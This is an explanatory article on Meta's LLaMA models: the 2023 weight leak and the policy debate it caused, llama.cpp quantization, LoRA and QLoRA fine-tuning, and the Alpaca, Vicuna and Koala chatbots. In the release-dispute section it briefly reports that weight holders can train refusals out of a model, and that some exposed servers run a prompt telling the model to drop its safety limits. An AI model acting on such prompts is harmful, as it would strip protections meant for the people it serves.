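# The open-weights model ecosystem that grew from Meta's LLaMA

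## The release of LLaMA and the leak of its weights

LLaMA (Large Language Model Meta AI) is a family of four language models that Meta announced on 24 February 2023. Meta gave copies to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted the weights on a public file-sharing network, and anyone with enough disk space could download a model that matched or beat GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, on most standard tests. Hobbyists, students and companies then built many tools and further models on those weights.

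A language model predicts what comes next in a text. It reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates its predictions using its weights (also called parameters), the numbers it learns in training. "7B" in a model's name means it has 7 billion weights. In pretraining, the first and by far the most expensive stage, the model adjusts its weights to better predict each next token in a vast body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text but has not been trained to follow instructions, so a user has to phrase a request as something to complete. The independent researcher Shawn Presser, posting as shawwn (2023), gave the example of typing "Simply put, the theory of relativity is" where a ChatGPT user would ask the question directly.

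Fine-tuning, a much shorter round of training on a smaller dataset, can turn a base model into a chatbot or fit it to a special task. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model and run it without anyone's permission. Users of a closed service such as ChatGPT only send text to the company's servers, where the weights stay.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. An open-source model must also have a licence that permits any use, and enough of its code and training data (or information about the data) must be available for others to study and rebuild the system. LLaMA was strictly neither when Meta released it in February 2023, because the weights went only to approved applicants, for non-commercial use. Meta did publish the code for running the models under an open-source licence, and it described the training data without distributing it. The leak made LLaMA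 open-weight in practice but did not change its licence.

### Small models, trained for longer

LLaMA's design starts from a 2022 result by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, usually called the Chinchilla scaling rule after the model they built with it. Training a model with N weights on D tokens takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed budget of operations can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best model for a given budget uses about 20 tokens per weight, or about 200 billion tokens for a 10B model.

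The Chinchilla rule minimises the compute used in training but ignores the compute needed to run the model afterwards. Generating each token takes roughly 2N operations for a model with N parameters, so a smaller model needs less compute for as long as people use it. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, therefore kept the models small and trained them well past the point where the rule would stop. They found that a 7B model was still improving after 1 trillion tokens.

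By rough arithmetic, training LLaMA-7B took about 3.3 times as many operations as training a 10B model on 200 billion tokens would have taken, but LLaMA-7B needs a third fewer operations to generate each token. If the two models were equally good, these savings would offset the extra training after about 4 trillion tokens of output. Meta had already paid for the training, so people who downloaded the weights bore only the cost of running the model, which its design had reduced.

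| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Tokens per weight | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 6.7 billion | 1.0 trillion | 149 | 82,432 |
| LLaMA-13B | 13.0 billion | 1.0 trillion | 77 | 135,168 |
| LLaMA-33B | 32.5 billion | 1.4 trillion | 43 | 530,432 |
| LLaMA-65B | 65.2 billion | 1.4 trillion | 21 | 1,022,362 |

The ratios in the fourth column are calculated from the published sizes and token counts. The long training applies mainly to the smaller models, while the 65B model almost exactly matches the Chinchilla rule. Its final training run used 2,048 A100s, Nvidia's data-centre processors of the time, for about 21 days. At the roughly $2 an hour that Presser quoted for renting one A100, that run would cost about $2 million, excluding earlier experiments. Touvron and colleagues estimated that developing the whole family used 2,048 A100s for about five months.

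The work came largely from the Paris office of FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research group. Two of the fourteen authors, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, left in 2023 to co-found the French AI company Mistral with Arthur Mensch.

Touvron and colleagues trained LLaMA only on publicly available data. Filtered web pages from the Common Crawl archive made up 67% of the mixture, and C4, another cleaned selection from the same archive, a further 15%. The rest was code from GitHub (4.5%), Wikipedia in 20 languages (4.5%), books (4.5%), scientific papers (2.5%) and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange (2%). Rights holders had not necessarily agreed to this use. The books came from Project Gutenberg, whose books are out of copyright, and Books3, a dataset that Presser had compiled. Authors sued Meta, and in June 2025 a US court ruled against thirteen of them, largely because it found the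 use "highly transformative" (Sookman, 2025, *Meta copyright AI success in recent legal battles*). In *HOBBS et al v PLATFORMS INC et COMPLAINT* (2026), a proposed class action, the plaintiffs allege that Meta took millions of books and articles from pirate sites to train Llama.

### What the benchmarks showed

LLaMA-13B beat GPT-3, a model more than ten times its size, on most tests, and this result drew the most attention. The table shows some of the scores, in per cent, that Touvron and colleagues reported.

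| Benchmark | GPT-3 175B | LLaMA-13B | Chinchilla 70B | PaLM 540B | LLaMA-65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 60.5 | 78.1 | 83.7 | 88.0 | 85.3 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 81.0 | 80.1 | 81.8 | 82.3 | 82.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the likely ending) | 78.9 | 79.2 | 80.8 | 83.4 | 84.2 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 57.6 | 56.4 | – | 53.4 | 60.2 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 43.9 | 46.9 | 67.5 | 69.3 | 63.4 |

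Touvron and colleagues report that the 13B model outperforms GPT-3, which is about ten times larger, "on most benchmarks". The qualifier is needed because the 13B model's lead is wide on BoolQ, tiny on HellaSwag, and absent on PIQA and OpenBookQA. Small gaps mean little, since the rival models' scores were taken from those models' own papers.

The largest model, LLaMA-65B, also had mixed results. It performed about as well as Chinchilla and PaLM, Google's largest model, on common-sense tests but fell several points behind both on MMLU. Touvron and colleagues suspected a shortage of books and papers in the training data, of which LLaMA had 177 gigabytes while its rivals had up to 2 terabytes. They also reported that LLaMA-65B beat Minerva-62B, a Google model with extra training in mathematics, on the school problems of GSM8k. LLaMA-65B led 69.7 to 68.5 when the testers took the most common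 of 100 answers, but Minerva led 52.4 to 50.9 on single answers. GPT-3 was also an outdated comparison by then. OpenAI's code-davinci-002 scored 77.4 on MMLU, while a version of LLaMA-65B with brief instruction tuning scored 68.9.

Still, nobody outside a few companies had previously had weights this good. Meta had released OPT in 2022, and a large international collaboration had released BLOOM, both with versions of about 175 billion weights. Touvron and colleagues judged that no open model could compete with Chinchilla or even with PaLM's 62B version. The 30B version of OPT scored 26.1 on MMLU, where guessing among the four options gives 25. Training BLOOM took 1.08 million GPU-hours, slightly more than LLaMA-65B, so money was not the main difference. But BLOOM had 2.7 times as many weights, so it can have seen only a fraction as much text. Presser, who had helped to start the open-model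 group EleutherAI, said that research groups' grand claims had let people down before, and that the first users' reports on LLaMA made him expect another "lemon".

### The leak

In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), its announcement of 24 February, Meta promised access "on a case-by-case basis" to academics, people in government and civil society, and industry research laboratories. It said the licence was non-commercial to prevent misuse. According to the instructions in Meta's *LLaMA* repository on GitHub, applicants filled in a Google form, and Meta emailed a personal download link to those it approved. They could then download complete copies of the model, and only the licence restricted them from sharing it.

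Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reports that a torrent of the files appeared on the message board 4chan on 3 March. People downloading a torrent pass pieces of the files to one another, so there is no central server to shut down. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* dates the post to the evening of Thursday 2 March, Indian time, and names the poster as "llamanon", in a thread where people tried out chatbots for role-play. Someone then opened a pull request, a proposal to change a project's files, on Meta's LLaMA repository to add the torrent link next to the application form. It was titled "save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently".

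Presser was among those who started the torrent download, which was slow. In the first files to arrive, he found that the leaker had left in the personal link from Meta, which still worked and was about 20 times as fast as the torrent. He publicised the link, and Meta disabled it within two hours. About 90 minutes after he set to work, Presser had the files on his own mirror, on a hosting service that doesn't charge for outgoing data. His repository, described by shawwn in *llama-dl*, offered all four models in a download of 235 billion bytes, or two bytes for each of their 117 billion or so weights. Computing reported that another researcher, Matthew Di Ferrante, compared the leaked files with Meta's official ones and found them identical.

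The poor output described in early reports was caused by Meta's example code, which chose each next word with settings that made the text ramble and had no penalty for repetition. After changing the settings, Presser thought LLaMA was close to GPT-3.

Meta did not deny the leak. A spokesperson acknowledged to Vice, in *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended the release strategy as balancing "responsibility and openness". The company continued to give approved researchers access and began sending takedown requests within days. On 20 March a contractor acting for the company sent GitHub Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), which named Presser's repository and asserted copyright in LLaMA. GitHub applied the notice to the repository and all its copies, 403 in total. These contained a download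 script, but GitHub had no control over the torrent.

### The dispute over release

Critics expected the model to be used for large-scale deception. In a tweet reproduced in gHacks' *Brace for impact*, the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish predicted a wave of personalised spam and phishing. Others worried less about any one use. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the more models with unknown capabilities are in circulation, "the more you're rolling the dice" on someone finding a dangerous one. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, speaking in CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, thought Meta had ended up with the worst possible arrangement, because the model was still fairly closed to the general public but open to any malicious actor who looked for it.

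On 6 June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about the leak in a letter from the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023). They acknowledged that open models let more people find and fix flaws, and that closed ones may entrench the largest firms. But they wrote that Meta "should have known" the weights would spread, and criticized it for publishing no assessment of that risk. They asked Meta to answer nine questions by 15 June, including how many researchers it had approved and how it had vetted them, what safeguards it had used against redistribution, what it had done since the leak to track abuse, and whether it had considered giving access through an API, which would have kept the model on its own servers.

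The letter's charge about redistribution is one of its stronger points, because Meta sent out complete copies of the model on the basis of a web form. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, thought that thousands of people had access and that one of them was very likely to leak the model, as they wrote in Normal Tech's *The LLaMA is out of the bag*. The senators also objected that LLaMA would write a letter begging for money in the voice of someone's son, while ChatGPT refused. A base model will continue any text it is given. A developer can train it to refuse some requests, but people who hold the weights can train those refusals out again.

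An API would have let Meta watch for abuse and cut off offenders. Meta defended releasing the weights by arguing that restricted access had kept researchers from learning how these models work and from reducing their bias, toxicity and false statements. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that researchers need the weights to study some questions, such as whether a model forms an internal picture of the world. In VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*, Christopher Manning, director of the Stanford AI Lab, argued that releasing LLaMA was not an "unacceptable risk" because it was weaker than the best closed models and not dramatically bigger than open ones already in circulation. He added that governments would often do better to regulate how models are used.

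No written answer from Meta to the nine questions appears to be public. Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat and told staff that week that the company remained committed to open science. By the following week, according to VentureBeat's *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries*, the press was reporting that the next version would be open to commercial users. Meta released that version in July and did allow commercial use.

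Narayanan and Kapoor had set a test in advance for whether the feared misuse would follow. In the essay's other edition, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, they pointed out that slightly weaker open models had been around for years without a documented case of malicious use outside research. They said the cost of writing lies or spam had never been what held such campaigns back. If a few more months passed after the leak without reports of malicious use, they argued, people should reconsider the risk. Three months later, the senators' examples of trouble with LLaMA were automated Tinder conversations and a Stanford chatbot, Alpaca, whose public demo gave false answers. These examples are weak evidence of misuse, which favours the sceptics for 2023, though phishing emails are not labelled with the model that wrote them.

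Later evidence concerns newer models and is harder to interpret. For SentinelLABS' *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026, security researchers scanned the internet over 293 days for computers running Ollama, a program for using language models on one's own machine. They found 175,108 publicly reachable machines in 130 countries, and the Llama family was the most common on them. At least 201 ran a standard prompt that told the model to drop its safety limits. They could read the operators' instructions for about a quarter of the models and judged that 7.5% of those could enable harm, according to a Reuters report in Carrier Management (2026). These figures cover exposed machines and apparent intentions, and nobody has counted victims. SentinelLABS notes that criminals and state-backed groups also use closed services, where the provider can at least detect them and close their accounts.

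## Running and fine-tuning LLaMA at home with llama.cpp and LoRA

After the leak, anyone could download LLaMA, but few home computers could run it. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, the 6.7 billion weights of the 7B model take up 13.4 GB, and the computer has to read all of them to generate each token. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) recalled that Meta's code required Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs). Gaming cards in early 2023 had at most 24 GB of memory, and the 65B model needs 130 GB at 16 bits. Fine-tuning a model takes about six times as much memory as running it at 16 bits. Within days of the leak, programmers got LLaMA running on home computers, mainly by storing each weight in fewer bits. Within three months, others had reduced the memory needed for fine-tuning by training a small addition to the model and leaving the original weights unchanged.

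### llama.cpp

Georgi Gerganov had already written ggml, a machine-learning library in C. On 10 March 2023 he created the repository for llama.cpp, a C/C++ program that runs LLaMA on a computer's CPU, without a GPU. He wrote in its first README that he had "hacked" it in an evening and had "no idea if it works correctly".

Gerganov could write llama.cpp in one evening because most of the parts already existed. The ggml walkthrough *GGML* reproduces his account of the work. He started from ggml's example program for GPT-J, an older open model with a very similar design. He read Meta's Python code to find the differences, such as an extra matrix in each layer, and changed the example to match. A development branch of ggml could already store weights in 4 bits. He never ran Meta's code, so he had no reference output and judged the program by the text it produced.

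In Gerganov's test run, the 7B model listed ten plausible steps for building a website, then kept repeating that a website "is known as a website when it is hosted". It took 61 milliseconds per token on a Mac, or about 16 tokens a second. By the next day, Willison (2023), in *Running LLaMA 7B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro with llama.cpp*, reported that llama.cpp also worked on his laptop. At first, the 4-bit version ran only on Apple's own chips and only with the 7B model. Gerganov added the larger models after working out, with other users' help, how to join the files into which Meta had split each one.

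### Storing a weight in four bits

Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so the program has to choose those values well. The original 4-bit format, q4_0, has a separate set for each block of 32 weights, according to the project's wiki page *Tensor Encoding Schemes*. The code of May 2023 works as follows:

1. Find the weight in the block that is furthest from zero and divide it by −8. The result is the block's scale.
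2. Divide every weight in the block by the scale and round to the nearest whole number between −8 and 7.
3. Store the 32 whole numbers, at 4 bits each, and the scale.
4. When the model runs, multiply each whole number by the scale to recover an approximate weight.

Suppose a block contains the five weights below and the other 27 are smaller in magnitude. The weight furthest from zero is −0.80, so the scale is 0.10.

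| Original weight | −0.80 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by the scale | −8.0 | 4.0 | 1.3 | 6.2 | 7.8 |
| Stored number | −8 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Recovered weight | −0.80 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Most of the errors are no more than half the scale. The last weight has a larger error because 7.8 would round to 8, which is out of range.

Blocks limit the effect of outliers. If the first weight were −8.0, the scale would be 1.0 and the other four weights would come back as 0, 0, 1 and 1. With one scale for a whole matrix, a single extreme weight could make millions of others this imprecise, but in q4_0 it can only affect the 31 others in its block.

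Each scale took 32 bits, which added one bit to each of the 32 weights sharing it, so each weight took 5 bits in total. The 7B model's 6.7 billion weights took 6.7 billion × 5 ÷ 8, or 4.2 billion, bytes. Users saw a file size of "3.9G" because their computers counted in units of about 1.07 billion bytes. The same arithmetic gives the sizes of the other models.

| Model | At 16 bits per weight | In q4_0, at 5 bits per weight |
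|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 13.4 GB | 4.2 GB |
| LLaMA-13B | 26.0 GB | 8.1 GB |
| LLaMA-33B | 65.0 GB | 20.3 GB |
| LLaMA-65B | 130.4 GB | 40.8 GB |

A laptop with 64 GB of memory could therefore hold the largest model. Running a model also takes memory for the text so far, 512 MB for 512 tokens in Gerganov's first version. On 19 May 2023, llama.cpp's *ggml : use F16 instead of F32 in Q4_0, Q4_1, Q8_0* halved the size of the scales, which brought q4_0 down to 4.5 bits per weight with no measured loss of quality. Smaller weights also made the program faster, since the processor spends much of its time fetching them from memory. With eight threads, the 7B model took 123 milliseconds per token at 16 bits and 44 in q4_0.

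### Loading the model without copying it

Early versions of llama.cpp read the weights from disk and copied them into the program's own memory. The operating system kept a second copy in its file cache, and the two copies competed for space. Justine Tunney, posting as Justine (2023), described how volunteers replaced this copying with mmap, a standard operating-system function that makes a file on disk appear at an address in memory. The program then uses the cached copy directly, so if the file is still in the cache from an earlier run, there is almost nothing to load.

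Tunney reported that the models loaded 100 times faster and used half as much memory. The volunteers' first attempt had gained only 18%, because it called mmap but still copied the data. The program can avoid copying only if the file on disk has exactly the layout that the program needs in memory. A contributor known as Slaren noticed that the 7B file already had this layout. The 65B model came in eight files with its matrices split between them, so Tunney wrote a converter that joined them into one.

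These gains apply to starting the program. Each token still needs all the weights, so a computer without enough memory to hold them gains little, and the user still has to wait while the model processes the prompt. The memory saved was only what a duplicate copy of the weights had taken up, but small machines often lacked that much. Tunney passed on a report of someone running LLaMA-13B on an old Android phone.

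### What quantization costs in quality

Gerganov wrote in March 2023 that he did not yet know how much quantization harmed the output. By May the project was publishing measurements of perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step. Lower is better. Quantizing to the q4_0 format raised the perplexity of the 7B model from 5.91 to 6.16, or about 4%, and that of the 13B model from 5.25 to 5.39, or 2.5%.

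For someone with a fixed amount of memory, the comparison between the two sizes matters more. The 13B model in 4 bits predicted text much better than the 7B model in 16 bits, and its file was just over half the size. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) found the same pattern in recent models that use tools to carry out tasks. A 4-bit version of the 9B Qwen 3.5 model was smaller, faster and more accurate than the 16-bit 4B version.

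Perplexity averages over ordinary text and can hide losses on harder tasks. Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, tested 13 of llama.cpp's formats on the 8B version of Llama 3.1, a 2024 model. The smallest 3-bit format hardly changed the score on HellaSwag, a common-sense test (71.9% against 72.5% at 16 bits), but lowered the score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 77.6% to 68.3%. A larger 3-bit format scored 74.1% on GSM8K. Both 3-bit formats belong to the newer "K-quant" family, which groups weights into super-blocks of 256 and also quantizes many of the scales.

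Quantization does more harm to long chains of reasoning, because small errors can build up from step to step. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) reports a large drop for the small model Qwen3-4B on AIME25, a set of competition mathematics problems, even at 4 bits. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) covers 76 combinations of model, method and bit-width. At the same number of bits, the loss of ability ranged from almost none to a large share, depending on the model's size, the quantization method and the task. The fact that 4-bit quantization did little harm to LLaMA on ordinary text is therefore a poor predictor of how well a 4B model will handle a long proof.

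The evidence is less clear for coding agents, which write a program, run it and revise it. *Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) compared 16-bit models with two kinds of 4-bit version, neither of them llama.cpp's, on 115 competition problems. It found no statistically significant loss of accuracy. But the strongest model, a 32B version of Qwen2.5-Coder, solved 13.9% of the problems at 16 bits and about 11% at 4 bits, and with so few problems solved, the significance test could easily miss a real loss of that size. The models also worked differently at 4 bits. Over three runs, the 7B version at 16 bits solved 17 problems without running any code and 10 after running some. With one of the 4-bit methods, it solved none without running code and 25 after running some.

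### Local models in 2026

In February 2026, Gerganov's company, ggml.ai, joined Hugging Face, the main host of open models. The two planned to make local models easier to install and to make llama.cpp work more smoothly with Transformers, the Hugging Face library that most model developers use for their releases.

A month later Gerganov mostly blamed the software around the model for the trouble people had finding local models that worked well with coding agents. An agent needs a harness, the program that carries out the model's requests to run code or open files, and a chat template, which turns a conversation into the exact format used in the model's training. Different groups write these parts, and a mistake in any of them makes the model look less capable than it is. He wrote that what users were seeing was "with very high probability still broken in some subtle way".

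A result from Mehboob and colleagues fits this explanation. Devstral, a 24B model built for agents, solved only about 5% of their problems at 16 bits, fewer than the 7B Qwen model. It tried to run code on 42% of the problems but made a valid request on only 8.7%, because most of its requests did not follow the required format. It is unknown how much better it would have done in a harness that suited it. By June, Gerganov was using the 27B model Qwen3.6 almost daily for "small mundane tasks" in maintaining his projects.

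### Why fine-tuning takes more memory

Running a model takes only enough memory for its weights and some working space. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so for each one the computer must also store a gradient, which shows which way to adjust it, and usually two running averages of past gradients, which the optimizer uses to set the step size. With 2 bytes for the weight, 2 for the gradient and 4 for each average, the total is 12 bytes per weight. The 65B model would therefore need 782 GB, or about ten data-centre GPUs with 80 GB each. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar figure of "more than 780 GB". Even the 7B model would need 80 GB, more than three of the largest gaming cards could hold.

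### LoRA

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, had published a way to avoid most of this cost two years before LLaMA. They were working at Microsoft on GPT-3, where a full copy of the model for every task was impractical. Their method freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k. The rank r is small, often 8 or 16. The product BA has the same shape as W, but it can change W in only r independent directions. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that adapting a model to a task needs few such directions, and on GPT-3 they found that a rank of one or two could be enough, even though the full matrices had a rank of up to 12,288.

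A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix in LLaMA-7B has 16.8 million entries. A rank-8 adapter for it has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or 256 times fewer. Hu and colleagues usually adapted two matrices per layer, the query and value matrices of the attention mechanism, through which each token draws on earlier ones. Doing this in all 32 layers gives 4.2 million trainable weights, about 0.06% of the model. At 12 bytes each, they need about 50 MB. The frozen weights need no gradients or running averages but must still be in memory.

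Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the model at first behaves as it did before. A is random because if both matrices were zero, neither would receive a gradient. After training, the user can add BA to W once and run the result at the original speed, or keep the adapter as a separate small file. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the file for each task from 350 GB to 35 MB. People could therefore share a fine-tuned LLaMA by sending only the adapter to anyone who already had the original weights.

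Eric Wang applied LoRA to LLaMA within days of llama.cpp's release. His project *Alpaca-LoRA* (2023), whose first version dates from 13 and 14 March, reproduced Stanford's chatbot Alpaca by training an adapter for the 7B model on Stanford's data. Training took less than five hours on one RTX 4090, a gaming card with 24 GB of memory. Wang had not tuned the training settings. From a handful of examples, he judged the answers comparable to Alpaca's, "though possibly with more minor mistakes". He pointed out the errors in these examples, including a claim that Emmanuel Macron was king of France, which Stanford's model had also made.

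### QLoRA

LoRA leaves the frozen weights as the main cost, and for the 65B model at 16 bits they alone take 130 GB. In May 2023 Dettmers and colleagues, at the University of Washington, combined LoRA with quantization. Their method, QLoRA, stores the frozen weights in 4 bits and converts them back to 16 bits, one matrix at a time, for each calculation. The gradients pass through the frozen matrices to the adapters, which stay at 16 bits. QLoRA saves memory in three ways:

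- **4-bit NormalFloat** spaces its 16 values unevenly. A model's weights mostly follow a bell curve, so the format puts more of the values near zero, where most weights lie. Across a range of models it gave an average perplexity of 27.4, against 34.3 with evenly spaced values.
- **Double quantization** also compresses the scales. One 32-bit scale for every 64 weights costs half a bit per weight, and storing the scales themselves in 8 bits cuts that to 0.127 bits. For the 65B model this saves about 3 GB.
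- **Paged optimizers** move the optimizer's running averages to the computer's main memory when a long piece of text would otherwise make the GPU run out.

The frozen weights of the 65B model then take about 34 GB, so Dettmers and colleagues could fine-tune it on a single 48 GB GPU. The 33B model fitted on a 24 GB gaming card and took less than 12 hours to train. They used the method to build a family of chatbots called Guanaco.

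"QLoRA: Efficient Finetuning of Quantized LLMs" found that the usual LoRA recipe, which puts adapters on only the query and value matrices, did not match full fine-tuning on LLaMA-7B. Putting adapters on all the main matrices of every layer closed the gap, and the adapters' rank made no difference. The additional adapters needed little extra memory, because a typical set for the 7B model took 26 MB while the 4-bit weights took about 5,000 MB.

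Dettmers and colleagues concluded that QLoRA matches full 16-bit fine-tuning. They showed this directly for models of up to 3B weights, but for the larger LLaMA models they compared QLoRA with 16-bit LoRA instead. QLoRA averaged 53.1% on the MMLU exam questions and 16-bit LoRA averaged 53.0%. This comparison did not test whether LoRA itself matches full fine-tuning in large models.

### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

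How well LoRA matches full fine-tuning depends largely on how much the adapter has to learn. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports experiments with ranks from 1 to 512, with the learning rate (the size of each training step) tuned separately for each. On small and medium datasets of instructions or worked reasoning, LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning. When the data exceeded the adapter's capacity, LoRA learned more slowly. It also needed a learning rate about ten times higher, so comparing the two methods at the same rate would make LoRA look worse than it is. As in the QLoRA experiments, adapters on the attention matrices alone did worse, even with as many trainable weights.

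In reinforcement learning, where a model tries problems and receives a reward for correct answers, rank 1 was enough. Thinking Machines had predicted this because an attempt marked right or wrong provides only about one bit of information. At that rate, 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each provide at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for the 8B Llama 3.1 has about 3 million weights. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a review, cites a similar finding that LoRA matched or slightly beat full training when LLaMA-7B was trained on human feedback.

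Other results are less favourable to LoRA. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) summarises a 2024 study of Llama-2-7B by Biderman and colleagues, in which adapters of rank 16 and 64 performed worse than full fine-tuning. Rank 256 closed the gap for instruction tuning but not for further pretraining, where the model has far more to learn. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods change the structure of the weight matrices in very different ways, so two models with similar scores may still differ internally.

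Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) present the strongest recent evidence against LoRA in *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*. They trained models to follow procedures with many branches, such as booking a trip or handling an insurance claim, and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to score the resulting conversations from 1 to 5. On the 55-step insurance procedure, full fine-tuning scored 4.47 for carrying out the task, while a rank-128 LoRA adapter scored 2.10. The gaps were smaller with GPT-4.1 as a second judge, but full fine-tuning always scored higher.

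Dennis and colleagues attribute this to the rank limit. They calculated that even the best possible rank-128 approximation would capture only 43–51% of the change that full fine-tuning made to the weights. But full fine-tuning may change the weights far more than the task requires, so this doesn't show that the rank limit was the cause. Biderman and colleagues found that the changes from full fine-tuning had a much higher rank than a typical adapter, yet LoRA caught up with full fine-tuning on instruction tuning. Dennis and colleagues also tried only one learning rate for LoRA, and on the travel task the higher ranks did worse, which looks more like overfitting than too little capacity.

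On Dennis and colleagues' travel task, a rank-32 adapter predicted the words of unseen conversations better than the fully fine-tuned model did, but was much worse at following the procedure. Thinking Machines, whose results were more favourable to LoRA, relied on that kind of prediction score for its supervised experiments, so it could have missed such failures. Home users can now avoid the problem with small models by fully fine-tuning them. Dennis and colleagues did this with their 3B model on a single RTX 5090 gaming card, though their 8B model took eight A100s.

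## How good the cheap chatbots Alpaca, Vicuna and Koala were

In March and April 2023, three university groups turned LLaMA into chatbots, each for a few hundred dollars or less. All three fine-tuned a LLaMA base model on text generated by OpenAI's models, a method called imitation training. The chatbots came close to OpenAI's own in early tests, which mostly measured which answers people or GPT-4 rated higher. Later tests showed much larger gaps in factual knowledge, mathematics and coding.

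### Alpaca

Researchers at Stanford released Alpaca on 13 March 2023. To teach a base model to follow instructions, they needed thousands of instructions with good responses, which people write slowly and at some cost. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, in *Alpaca*, describe how they got a model to write them:

1. They took 175 instructions with responses that people had written for an earlier project, Self-Instruct.
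2. They showed examples from this set to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3.5 family, and prompted it to write more instructions and the responses to them. This produced 52,000 examples for less than $500.
3. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the examples for three hours on eight A100s, which cost less than $100.

The fine-tuning took 24 GPU-hours. Meta had used 82,432 GPU-hours to pretrain the same model, about 3,400 times as many. Stanford's $600 therefore paid to change how the model responded to requests, while nearly all of its language ability and factual knowledge came from Meta's pretraining.

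The five student authors then compared Alpaca's answers with those of text-davinci-003, without knowing which model had written each. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. With so few comparisons, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way, so either model could have been somewhat better. The test tasks were also fairly easy, such as writing emails and social media posts. Vicuna's makers later said that the best chatbots handled this set so well that people struggled to tell their answers apart.

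Taori and colleagues acknowledged that their test was limited and put a demo online for others to try. They had already noticed that Alpaca made things up more often than text-davinci-003. For example, it gave the capital of Tanzania as Dar es Salaam, which Dodoma replaced in 1974. Its answers were also shorter than ChatGPT's, because text-davinci-003 wrote short answers. The team soon took the demo down, citing hosting costs and "the inadequacies of our content filters", and said the demo had mostly served its purpose.

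### Vicuna

Vicuna followed on 30 March from LMSYS, a group with members from Berkeley, Stanford and three other universities. LMSYS collected about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their chats with ChatGPT. These contained real requests and often ran over several turns, while each of Alpaca's examples was a single exchange. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) reports that training the 13B model took a day on eight A100s. Renting spare cloud capacity at a discount cut the cost from about $1,000 to $300.

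To test Vicuna, LMSYS had GPT-4 write ten questions in each of eight categories. GPT-4 then read Vicuna's answer to each question alongside a rival's and scored both out of 10. The table shows the total scores over all 80 questions.

| Rival | Rival's total | Vicuna's total | Vicuna's total as a share of the rival's |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 513 | 694 | 135% |
| Alpaca-13B | 583 | 704 | 121% |
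| Google's Bard | 664 | 655.5 | 99% |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 | 92% |

The last row is the source of the claim that Vicuna had "90%* ChatGPT quality", but the share of points a model earned is a poor measure of its relative ability. LLaMA-13B, a base model that often fails to answer the question, still earned 74% as many points as Vicuna. Vicuna's total also varied by 66 points depending on which model GPT-4 was comparing it with. GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer equal to or better than ChatGPT's on only 45% of the questions.

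In a note to the claim, LMSYS called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". It also warned that GPT-4 was not very good at judging code and mathematics, and that Vicuna was weak at mathematics and reasoning.

### Koala and the terms of release

Berkeley released Koala on 3 April. *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, a leaked Google memo published by Patel and Ahmad (2023), puts its training cost at $100 and reports that users preferred Koala to ChatGPT or had no preference in more than half of comparisons. The memo presents this as proof that people could not tell the two apart, but the figure counts every tie in Koala's favour. For example, if users preferred ChatGPT 45% of the time and Koala 25%, with 30% ties, Koala would be "equal or better" in 55% of comparisons even though ChatGPT won almost twice as often.

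LLaMA's licence barred recipients from passing on its weights, so Koala's model card, *Koala*, offers only the differences between Koala's weights and LLaMA's. If fine-tuning had changed a weight from 0.40 to 0.43, the file would contain 0.03. Anyone who had LLaMA could add the differences to its weights to get Koala, but the differences alone did not work as a chatbot. This let Berkeley share its work without distributing Meta's. Unlike a LoRA adapter, the file has a number for every weight, so it saves no space. Releasing only the differences kept few people out in practice, because LLaMA's weights had leaked.

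The memo argues that small updates shared separately from the original weights are independent of Meta's licence. Koala's makers did not rely on that argument. Their model card applies the LLaMA licence to the weight differences and forbids any use outside academic research.

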